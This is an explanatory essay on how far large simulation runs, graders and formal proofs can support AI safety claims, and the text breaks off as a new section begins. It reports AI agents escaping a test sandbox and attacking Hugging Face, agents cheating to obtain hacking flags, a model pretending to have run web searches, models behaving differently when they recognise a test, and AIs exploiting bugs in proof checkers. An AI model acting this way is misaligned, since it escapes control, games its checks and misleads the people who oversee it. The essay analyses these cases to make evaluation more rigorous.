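# Large Computed Simulation Results as Evidence in AI Safety Evaluation

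## What large computed results are and what they are used to claim

Companies that build AI systems, and the government institutes that test them, base many of their claims about safety and capability on very large computations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) drew on about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, some of which the company cut off at a user's message so that a newer model could write the next reply. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network, where the model completed all 32 steps of an attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents that ran continuously for 15 days.

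All of these are computed results, meaning findings that somebody obtained by running a program rather than by deriving the outcome by hand. No one could have worked out "3 in 10" from the design of Claude Mythos Preview or from the way Anthropic trained it, so AISI had to run the attack ten times and count. How well such a count supports a claim depends a good deal on what exactly ran and on what the claim is.

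### Runs, harnesses and graders

A run is one execution of the tested system from start to finish. It may be a single reply or several days of work by an agent, meaning a model that takes many actions in a row through software tools. This makes the number of runs a slippery measure of size: OpenAI's study has a great many short runs, and AISI's has ten long ones. (The 20 hours are human working time, not the length of a run. AISI tracks the model's own effort in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

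A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To let it act, testers wrap it in a harness, software that supplies its tools, memory, budget and stopping rules. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, divides this software into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records every step and adds up the scores. According to the guide, anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and its harness together. So the same model may well get a different score in a different harness.

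The grader decides whether a run counts as a success or a failure. It can be a person, a short program or another model. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books flights, the transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked the flight, but a sensible grader checks the airline's database for a reservation instead. Ordinary conversation has no such record to check, so *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's result, used an older model, GPT-5 Thinking, to label replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. Every rate in that paper is a rate of labels, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the labelling.

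### What people mean by "simulation"

A simulation is a computation meant to represent something outside it. Evaluators use the word for several quite different set-ups, and it matters which one they mean.

Sometimes the real model runs on a large stock of inputs. For example, OpenAI replays conversations that real people started, and the model whose behaviour it wants to forecast writes the new replies. The only simulated part is the future, because past conversations stand in for future ones.

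Sometimes the real model runs in a simulated environment. In AISI's test, the model attacks a simulated corporate network. OpenAI did something similar for coding agents, which read files, run commands and send network requests. An unreleased agent with access to live systems might do the damage that the test is meant to forecast, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses.

Engineers who test self-driving vehicles know this set-up well. In *Using simulation*, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai describe stages of increasingly realistic testing. In the least realistic stage, an image classifier runs on a desktop computer and receives picture files. In a later stage, a golf cart drives on rollers indoors towards a panel showing a person or a car. Tests on a track and then on public roads are more realistic still. The learned component is real throughout, and more of the world around it is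 real at each stage.

Sometimes a model imitates another party, usually a person. In τ2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a second model plays the customer. *Generative Agents*, which Park and colleagues built in 2023, simulates a town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with a record of the character's experiences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the best-known episode, in which a user planted the idea of a Valentine's Day party and the characters passed on invitations and mostly turned up on time. Later systems have simulated up to a million agents. Using the party as evidence of how news travels among people is only as reliable as the models' resemblance to people.

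A simulated society can belong to either of the last two types, depending on the claim. *Emergence World* studies how an AI agent behaves over a long time among other AI agents, so its agents don't need to resemble humans. Using the same 15 days of records as evidence about human politics would require much more support.

Most safety evaluations run the real model and simulate only its surroundings. This is an advantage over a simulated car crash, where equations replace the car and may approximate it poorly. The main doubt in a safety evaluation is whether the inputs, tools and simulated users are realistic.

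### Can, how often, never

An existence claim is a claim that something can happen. "AI agents can break out of an isolated test environment" is an existence claim about safety. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts how agents under test at OpenAI did this in July 2026, and how about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Claude Mythos Preview can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network" is an existence claim about capability.

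A rate claim states how often something happens under given conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies that Williams and colleagues sampled after release. AISI's 3 in 10 is also a rate, as well as proof that the model can complete the attack. The stated conditions matter, because a later version of the same model finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

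A universal claim is a claim that something never happens, whatever the input. A safety example is "Nothing this agent does will get it out of its sandbox" (a closed-off environment for running untrusted software). A capability example is that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, however anyone prompts it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a basic asymmetry in the field. Mainstream AI research has to demonstrate what a system can do, while safety research has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do. For safety research, the 0.1% of cases that a system failed are therefore more informative than a score of 99.9%.

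One success is enough to show that a model can do something, because the model has done it and others can check the record. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and its seven failures don't weaken the evidence that it can succeed. More runs help establish this kind of existence claim only by giving a success more chances to occur.

A claim that a system "never" fails covers every input, including those nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{400}$ possible strings of a hundred words, so even a billion tests would cover a negligible fraction of them. A million passes are evidence about how often the system fails, but they cannot show that no input breaks it. If such an input exists and the testers have not reached it yet, they have the same clean list of passes they would have if it did not exist. Kang and Kim formalize this argument using Alan Turing's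 work on what programs can decide, and they trace the practical version to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who remarked in 1970 that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

An exception is a system small enough for testers to list and check every case, which settles the matter. A real computer has billions of bits of memory, so nobody can check every state it might be in.

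Chance makes "always" harder still, since the same model may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Anthropic's guide has a pair of measures for this. The first, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all $k$ succeed. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and makes three independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}3 = 1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}3 = 0.75^3 \approx 42\%.$$

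With ten attempts, the chance that the agent succeeds at least once is almost exactly 100%, and the chance that it succeeds every time is below 6%. An evaluator who wants to show that the agent *can* do the task and one who wants to show that it does so *reliably* will draw opposite conclusions from the same runs.

Running more simulations most directly strengthens claims about rates, because it gives a more precise estimate of how often something happens. But even a very low rate does not show that a failure never happens. OpenAI notes that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

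### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification means checking that a computation did what it was meant to do, and validation means checking a simulation against the real thing it represents. A program can easily pass the first check and fail the second, for example by following its specification exactly but simulating a network unlike any real company's. OpenAI could validate its forecasts because it released the models, ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the numbers. AISI can't do the same, because nobody is going to let the model attack a real company to find out whether the simulated one was realistic.

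Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, has a stated property. It is a different activity from verification, not a stricter form of it. The usual proof, as Kang and Kim describe it, shows that the system starts in a permitted state and that no single step leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one. This covers every run of the modelled system without running anything, but the deployed system may differ from the model.

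In a safety case, a developer sets out its evidence and argues from it, step by step, that releasing a system for a stated use would be acceptably safe. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presumes that the system is unsafe until someone convincingly argues otherwise. In the paper's sketch of a safety case, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below $10^{-7}$. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The scope specifies who has access and allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new case.

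In a safety case, a computed result serves as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists simulation results as evidence alongside data and test results, and puts formal methods in a separate family. An argument has to connect the evidence to the claim. For example, if the evidence is that a model failed 200 hacking tasks and the claim is that it cannot do serious harm, someone has to argue that the tasks were no harder than real attacks and that the testers made a serious effort to get the best out of the model. No feasible number of runs could directly measure a yearly probability of $10^{-7}$. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say such cases create a false sense of assurance.

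### How a large result can mislead

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct a faulty computation, faulty scoring or an unrealistic setting. They may also make these problems harder to notice, because a figure based on a million runs looks reliable regardless of how it was produced.

The computation can go wrong. Ryan and colleagues used a driving simulator that processed only about 57 seconds of real-time data per minute, so it fell steadily behind, and its timing varied so much between tests that they could not repeat them. An error can also be as small as one wrong number. Williams and colleagues at one stage used a rate of 74 per 100,000 instead of the correct 267.7, an error they found and disclosed themselves. Their method had appeared slightly better on average than the simplest possible forecast (that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one), but after the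 correction it was slightly worse, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Scoring can produce both false failures and false successes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the simulated customer a better result, but the test as written marked it as a failure. When a strong model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic's engineers now take this as a sign of a broken task more often than of an incapable model. False successes are worse for an existence claim, which needs one genuine instance. In the July incident, by OpenAI's account, most of the agents had already obtained the "flag", the token that proves a hacking task complete, by cheating. A grader that checked only for the flag would have credited them with a skill they had not shown.

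Finally, the simulated setting can be unlike the real one. Before looking at the post-release data, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the rate they found was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the environment in which they generated the replies and the one in which ChatGPT runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change what it does. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified nearly all the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, more runs of the same test will only record the same good behaviour.

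## How a computed result differs from a proof

Passed tests cannot show that a program never fails. Kang and Kim make this argument formally. Part of their conclusion follows from logic alone, and part depends on how they define their terms.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose the system under test is a program $P$, and the testers have defined exactly what counts as a violation, such as a connection to a machine outside the sandbox.

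1. Anyone can check a single run. They give $P$ an input $x$, let it run for $s$ steps and look for a violation. Write $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ if there is one. (The step limit matters, because without it the checker might wait forever.)
2. $P$ is unsafe if $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ holds for some input and some number of steps. A single such pair settles the question. Logicians call the pair a witness, and security engineers call it an exploit.
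3. $P$ is safe if no such pair exists, so safety is a statement about every input and every number of steps: $\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$.
4. A passed test settles one pair.
5. There are infinitely many pairs and only finitely many tests, so a safe program and an unsafe one can produce the same clean record.
6. Passed tests therefore never assure safety. Only a proof about all the pairs at once can do that.

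Logicians write $\Sigma_1$ for statements of the form "some case passes this check" and $\Pi_1$ for statements of the form "every case passes this check". The paper's title comes from this notation.

The first five steps are hard to dispute, but the sixth depends on what Kang and Kim mean by "assure". They count a statement as assured when somebody has a derivation of it in a consistent formal system chosen in advance. A derivation is either available or it isn't, so assurance has no degrees, and without a proof, a system that has passed ten billion tests is no more assured than one that has passed ten. They call a system with a clean record and no proof a "lucky guesser". Someone who treats evidence as a matter of degree can accept every step of the argument and still trust the system with ten billion passes far more.

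### Why a better search does not help

Failed attacks do not prove that a sandbox is secure, even when the attacker is very strong. A model trained on every exploit ever written could attack a sandbox for a month, find nothing, and still have missed a vulnerability.

Kang and Kim prove that no method can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. Their proof starts from Turing's 1936 result that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They show that detecting unsafe programs is at least as hard. Given any program $M$ and a program $Q$ known to be unsafe, one can build a new program that first simulates $M$, without affecting anything else, and then behaves like $Q$. The new program commits $Q$'s violation if and only if $M$ stops. A method that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore also reveal which programs stop,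 which Turing proved impossible.

The clever attacker, which Kang and Kim call a proposer, suggests candidate exploits in any order it chooses. A checker runs each one, and the search returns "unsafe" at the first success. If the proposer uses up its budget without a success, the search returns "no exploit".

Every "unsafe" answer is correct, because the checker has run the exploit and confirmed that it works, so all the mistakes are "no exploit" answers. If there were only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could put those programs in a table, look up each new program there first, and trust the search for everything else. Together, the table and the search would sort every program correctly, which is impossible. So the search wrongly clears infinitely many unsafe programs. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the proposer chooses its candidates, so it applies to a frontier model as much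 as to a script that tries every input in alphabetical order.

Without a budget limit, a proposer that eventually tries every candidate will find an exploit if one exists, but on a safe program it will run forever without confirming that the program is safe.

The "infinitely many programs" in this result include the artificial ones in the proof, which simulate some other program before they do anything else. We therefore can't infer from the result how often a search errs on sandboxes that companies actually build. A search could be right about every system that anyone ever deploys and still be wrong about infinitely many others. A better proposer also finds more exploits within the same budget, as Kang and Kim agree, so its failure to find one is better evidence that none exists than a weak proposer's failure. The proposition rules out certainty from a failed search, but it doesn't otherwise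 limit how confident a failed search should make us.

### Three objections

Turing's theorem is about idealized machines with unlimited memory, but a real machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, and in principle someone could check them all. Kang and Kim answer that there are far too many to check in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible contents, or about $10^{2466}$.

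That answer is a good objection to checking states one at a time. But it rests on an estimate of how much computation is needed, not a proof of impossibility, and that amount depends on the method. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who moved from formal methods to testing, describes several ways to reduce the number of states to check. For example, when every computer in a network is interchangeable, a verifier can treat arrangements that differ only in labelling as one case, which divides the work by an enormous factor. The saving is much smaller in a ring of computers, and there is none in a system without symmetry, so finiteness helps much more with some systems than with others.

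A second reply to Kang and Kim is that hardly anyone who approves an aircraft or a chatbot needs to know that it will never fail. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of $10^{-9}$ failures per flight hour for aircraft and $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle objects. Enough random runs can support a claim that the failure rate is below such a threshold, and Kang and Kim's argument does not apply to that kind of claim.

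But a failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose one prompt in a trillion breaks a model's safeguards. Ordinary users will almost never hit it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time, making the model's failure rate 100% on that attacker's inputs. He and colleagues similarly describe conditions such as the weather by how often they occur, but assume the worst case for anything that reacts to the system, such as a person trying to defeat its safety measures. The objection is good when failures happen by chance but poor when somebody is looking for them, as OpenAI's agents were when they left their sandbox in July 2026.

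The third objection is that people do prove particular programs safe. Kang and Kim agree, and their argument reaches the same conclusion. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a given program may still have a proof, just as people prove individual theorems without a universal method for proving them.

### A proof in a few lines

In the usual safety proof, an invariant is the property that all permitted states share. Here is a toy example.

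An agent pays bills through a harness with a budget of 100 dollars. Let $b$ be the budget left and $t$ the total paid. At the start, $b = 100$ and $t = 0$. When the agent asks to pay an amount $r$, the harness pays only if $0 \le r \le b$. After paying, it subtracts $r$ from $b$ and adds $r$ to $t$. The claim is that $t$ never exceeds 100.

The invariant is "$b + t = 100$ and $b \ge 0$".

- At the start, $100 + 0 = 100$.
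- After a payment, $(b - r) + (t + r) = b + t = 100$, and $b - r \ge 0$ because the harness checked that $r \le b$.
- After a refusal, nothing has changed.

So $t = 100 - b \le 100$ after any number of requests.

The proof covers every sequence of requests from every possible agent. Even if a model far more capable than its designers made the requests, the total would stay within 100, because the proof is about the harness, which is simple. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing the system around an agent so that it has a safety proof before anyone deploys it. Looking for a proof afterwards may fail, because the system may be unsafe, or safe for reasons that nobody can turn into a proof.

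A sandbox works on the same principle, since its monitor blocks forbidden actions regardless of the program's goals. But the monitor can only block actions that pass through it, so someone still has to show that every way out goes through the monitor. Unless they can list all the ways out, that is another claim about every case.

### Computations that are proofs

A computation can also be a proof if it checks every possible case. Suppose a permission filter has 20 on/off settings, which gives $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, and engineers want to know whether any of them lets an agent delete files. If a program tries them all and finds none that does, the engineers have proved that no combination allows deletion, assuming the program ran correctly.

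Suppose instead that the program tries 1,048,576 combinations drawn at random, with repeats allowed. It does the same amount of work, but it draws some combinations more than once and on average misses about 37% of them, or some 386,000. A clean result is decent evidence that few combinations are dangerous, but it doesn't prove that none is. The exhaustive check is a proof because somebody knows that the list of cases is complete.

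The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how badly a sample can mislead. The problem is whether you can split the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that such a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

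Heule and colleagues prove half of this result, an existence claim, by giving a split for 7,824 that a computer can check in a second. The other half is the universal claim that none of the $2^{7825}$ (about $10^{2355}$) possible splits for 7,825 works, and no computer could check that many one by one.

They proved it by reasoning about many splits at a time. First they translated the problem into a logical formula with a true/false variable for each number to record its group. The formula requires that the three numbers in each triple not all share a group. A program then divided the problem into exactly one million subproblems by fixing the groups of some of the numbers, and a SAT solver (a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy a formula) worked on each one. For example, if 3 and 4 are both in the first group, the solver deduces that 5 must be in the second, which rules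 out every split that puts all three in the first. The solver reached a contradiction in every subproblem, and a separate check confirmed that the subproblems covered every possible split. The computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processor cores.

This result bears on Kang and Kim's argument about finite machines. They are right that nobody can visit $2^n$ states when $n$ is large. Here a computer used brute computing power to settle a question about $2^{7825}$ possibilities in about two days, but it did so by finding a proof, as their argument requires.

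For the numbers up to 7,824, a split does exist, but Heule and colleagues report that only one of the million subproblems has a solution. Somebody who picked 100,000 subproblems at random and solved each one correctly would have a 90% chance of finding no solution. They might well conclude, wrongly, that no split exists, because their results would look exactly like results for 7,825, where that conclusion is true.

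### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians had argued about computations like this for decades. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite set of configurations and checked each one by computer.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof in 1979. In his view, a proof should convince a rational person, consist of purely logical steps, and be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can read through and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that Appel and Haken had filled a gap in a traditional proof with a well-designed experiment, and that accepting their result as a theorem would change the meaning of "theorem".

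Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied that surveyability comes in degrees and depends on the reader. A proof that a student cannot follow is still a proof, so one that a professional cannot follow may be a proof too. Others pointed out that mathematicians have always split proofs into cases, and that Appel and Haken simply had many of them.

Tymoczko was right that trusting the computer is partly a matter of experience, since programs have bugs and hardware fails. But calling both the computer proof of the four colour theorem and a safety evaluation "experiments" obscures a difference between them. The experimental part of the proof is whether the computer did its work correctly. If it did, the theorem holds for every map. A safety evaluation, even if every run was flawless and every grade correct, still doesn't establish how the model would behave on inputs outside the test.

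In practice, mathematicians have answered Tymoczko by shrinking the part that people need to survey. A computer can write out its reasoning as a certificate, which a much simpler program can check step by step. The four colour theorem has had a formal proof of this sort since 2005.

The triples problem pushed the method to an extreme. The solver's written reasoning came to almost 200 terabytes, and to 14 terabytes after compression, which was still too much to share. So Heule and colleagues published a file of 68 gigabytes that records how they divided the problem. Anyone can use it to regenerate the full proof and then check it. (It therefore saves the checker from the search for a good division, though not from solving the pieces again.)

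The checker is also a program and may have bugs. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) made this point about existing checkers in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, and designed a proof format so explicit that a working checker fits in 25 lines of Python. They then used Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, to prove that a checker for this format never accepts an invalid proof, and they ran the proven checker on the triples problem. A sceptic still has to trust Coq and confirm that the logical formula correctly expresses the problem about triples. The program that Heule and colleagues wrote to produce the formula has 19 lines, which is short enough for a person to survey.

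What a certificate doesn't supply is understanding. Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this type as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They did extract one piece of explanation by looking at what all the valid splits up to 7,824 have in common. Every one of them puts 5,180 and 5,865 together in one group, and 625 and 7,800 together in the other. But

$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2 = 625^2 + 7800^2,$$

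so 7,825 can't join either group. Even this leaves unexplained why those four numbers always fall where they do. For safety work the lack of understanding has a cost, because a certificate for one version of a system gives engineers little idea of whether the next version will pass.

### What can still go wrong after a proof

Kang and Kim list four assumptions behind a checked proof that a system is safe: the checker is sound, the theory behind the proof is consistent, the formal definitions capture what people meant by "safe", and the mathematical model matches the deployed system.

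Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs as code. A small component, the kernel, checks each step, so in principle people need to trust only the kernel. In the summer of 2026, the kernel turned out to have several bugs that each let a user prove "False" and therefore any statement, since everything follows from a contradiction.

Patrick Hulin found one hole in Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the 22 July release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). Exploiting the hole required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, was not affected.

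A worse case followed on 25 July, when somebody published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Openwall (2026) reports that the Lean kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof. According to the postmortem excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handles certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

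Two separate checkers, Lean's kernel and Nanoda, accepted the same false proof. According to the notes for Lean version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the two had different bugs, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two programs written by different people are unlikely to make the same mistake about a proof written in good faith, but they offer much less protection against somebody who studies both and builds a proof to get past them.

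In September, OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found using the company's internal models. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026) describe one that depended on the order in which the kernel had processed earlier queries. Another overflowed a 32-bit counter on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Nanoda caught the exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the first bug, but it accepted the bogus proof that used the third.

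All three September bugs need deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician who writes proofs in good faith is unlikely to trigger them. But an AI system under pressure to get proofs accepted might exploit a bug in the checker if that is the easiest way to succeed. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Graders in AI evaluations have the same problem, and a typical grader is much easier to exploit than the Lean kernel.

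A proof is only as reliable as its theory, meaning the axioms and rules it uses. For safety claims, the theory needs relatively little. If it is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, every safety claim it proves is true. Suppose such a theory proves that a program is safe, but some input causes a violation after a finite number of steps. Anyone can confirm that violation by calculation, and the theory can prove the result of the calculation. The theory would then prove both that the program is safe and that it isn't, so it would be inconsistent.

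Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this assumption never goes away. But it is the least worrying of the four, because mathematicians share it across all their proofs and have studied it for a century, whereas the safety of each new system is a new assumption.

A proof applies only to the quantities it defines. In the toy example, the proof shows that $t$, the total of the payments that the harness makes, stays within 100. Suppose that the agent pays 10 dollars for a subscription that renews each month and bills the customer's card directly. After a year the customer has lost 120 dollars and $t$ is still 10. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't limit the customer's total loss, which is what the customer cared about.

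OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 raise the same issue on a large scale. According to Kang and Kim, the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published about 720 manuscripts. Many come with Lean files, and one set concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The result is that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. If this is what it appears to be, it is a major theorem.

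When the kernel accepts a manuscript's Lean file, the reader mostly needs to know whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the text. A person has to read the definitions to find out, and OpenAI's catalogue lists its own formal statements as unchecked. Manuscripts without a Lean file have no certificate, so mathematicians have to referee them like any other paper. OpenAI warns that some of these may contain errors. The 720 manuscripts therefore don't all have equal standing as proofs. The model's failure to produce anything on the other problems is little evidence of anything, because a failed search for a proof doesn't show that no proof exists.

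A proof applies to a deployed system only if the system satisfies the proof's assumptions. The toy proof assumes that the harness handles requests one at a time. Suppose the real harness runs on two servers, and the agent sends two requests for 80 dollars at the same instant. Each server reads a budget of 100 dollars, approves the payment and sends the money, for a total of 160 dollars. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the deployed harness, which can process two requests at once.

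Pure mathematics doesn't have this problem, because its results don't have to match a deployed system. In security, an adversary actively looks for mismatches between the model and the deployed system. Kang and Kim argue that the July escape was a case of this. OpenAI's testers had treated the sandbox's package registry as a channel for downloading software, but the real registry could also be made to send requests of its own. A valid proof about the testers' version of the registry would not have prevented the escape.

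### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to take proof much further. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

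The case for the programme starts from Kang and Kim's point that tests don't settle how a system behaves on untried inputs, and from the fear that a very capable system will find the inputs its testers missed. Until recently, the main objection was that proofs take too much work. Donaldson gives the standard example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. It has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code. When its developers added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year.

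Language models may be changing this. Donaldson thinks the frontier models of late 2025 are far better at writing formal proofs than earlier models, and used one to prove a sizeable result in Lean without having used Lean before. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents implemented the compression library zlib and proved properties of their implementation. Nobody has to trust the model that writes such a proof, because a proof checker verifies it. Donaldson now leads Keystone, a project to build formally verified software for running large language models.

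Making proofs easier to write doesn't make it easier to say what needs proving, though. "The harness never pays out more than 100 dollars" has an obvious formal version, but "the assistant never manipulates a user" has none that anyone agrees on. Better proof-writing also doesn't supply an accurate model of the world, a point He et al. press against methods that rely on explicit models of the environment. A model of city traffic has to allow for everything that might happen. Since nobody knows exactly what that includes, the modellers add a safety margin, which admits many situations that never occur. The verifier has to treat these situations as possible, so it either cannot certify a car that is in fact safe or certifies only a uselessly high bound on its crash rate. He et al. know of no self-driving car that anyone has proved free of crashes in real traffic.

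These criticisms apply strongly to a proof that an entire AI system will do no harm in the world, but much less to proofs about the software around the model, such as a payment limit or a sandbox, where the specification is short and engineers control most of the environment. The toy example succeeded because it required no facts about the agent.

### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers have been proving properties of neural networks directly for years, mostly robustness. For example, a network that correctly labels an image as a stop sign is robust around that image if no change below a certain size, in any combination of pixels, alters the label. This claim covers infinitely many images, and a verifier can sometimes prove it.

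One method pushes whole ranges of values through the network instead of single values. It is fast, but it tends to overestimate the range of possible outputs. Suppose that an input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, that two units each copy it, and that the output is the first copy minus the second. The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges does not record that the two copies are equal, so it computes that the output lies between $0 - 1 = -1$ and $1 - 0 = 1$. Over many layers, such errors accumulate until the bounds are too wide to be useful.

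An exact method avoids this by considering cases. In many networks each unit is either "off", with output zero, or "on", with output equal to its input. Once the verifier knows which units are on, the rest is simple algebra. But a network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an exact method called Reluplex to prove properties of networks of about this size, built as prototypes for a drone collision-avoidance system. Later verifiers combine ranges with case-splitting and have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters. Frontier language models are several orders of magnitude larger. He and colleagues still list the amount of computation, which can grow exponentially, among the main obstacles to proofs about complex AI models.

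The type of property limits what can be proved at least as much as the size of the network does. Robustness around one image concerns only small changes to that image, so proving it doesn't establish that the network recognizes stop signs in general. Proving that would require a formal definition of a stop sign, which nobody has.

Claims about overall performance can be proved when the task has a precise definition. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that they had trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so it is easy to prove the exact accuracy on the whole domain this way. With forty numbers there would be $64^{40}$ inputs, far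 too many to run. A claim about a rate can also be proved if the domain is finite and the weighting of its members is known.

They therefore looked for compact proofs, which use an understanding of how the network computes its answer to cover many inputs at once. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, such as a lower bound on accuracy well below the true figure. A more faithful understanding of the network gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. This makes proof length a rather neat test of an explanation's quality. The main difficulty was that real networks contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these allowances add up.

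### Proving a rate

He and colleagues propose a compromise they call provable probabilistic safety, where the goal is to prove that the probability of failure in real use is below a threshold $\theta$. They consider provable deterministic safety, their term for a proof that the system never fails in any scenario, out of reach for systems such as self-driving cars.

They divide the possible scenarios into two regions. In one, engineers use formal verification to prove that no failure occurs. For everything outside it they run simulations, count the failures, and add allowances for three sources of error. The system passes if

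$$\hat{p} + e_{\text{sampling}} + e_{\text{system}} + e_{\text{world}} < \theta.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the failure rate observed in simulation, and $e_{\text{sampling}}$ covers chance variation, since another set of runs would have given a slightly different rate. The allowance $e_{\text{system}}$ covers differences in behaviour between the simulated and real systems, and $e_{\text{world}}$ covers differences between the simulated and real environments.

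For example, let $\theta$ be 100 failures per million uses, and suppose that the simulation shows 20 per million with a sampling error of at most 30 per million. That leaves 50 per million for the other two allowances together. More runs would reduce the sampling error and leave a little more room for the other two allowances, but would not reduce those allowances themselves.

Most AI safety evaluations run the real model, so the simulated system is comparatively close to the real one, but the simulated environment can be very different from the real environment. Williams and colleagues' forecast of GPT-5.4's calculator misuse was off by 335 per million replies, more than six times the margin left in the example.

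The proposal usefully puts this gap into the same inequality as the failure count, so an evaluator has to give it a number, but nobody has a general way to find that number. He et al. suggest comparing simulated scenarios with recorded real ones and concentrating on the dangerous cases where the two differ most, though they acknowledge that such gaps are still difficult to measure in complicated environments. Until somebody can bound $e_{\text{world}}$ with data from outside the simulation, "provable" applies to only part of the sum.

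## Whether a simulation can be evidence about the world

The need for outside data raises the question of what people can learn about the world from a simulation alone. Philosophers of science have argued about this since at least the 1990s, mostly using simulations of weather, galaxies and drifting particles as examples. In those cases the computer simulates everything, but an AI evaluation usually runs the real model, so the arguments apply to only some parts of the evaluation.

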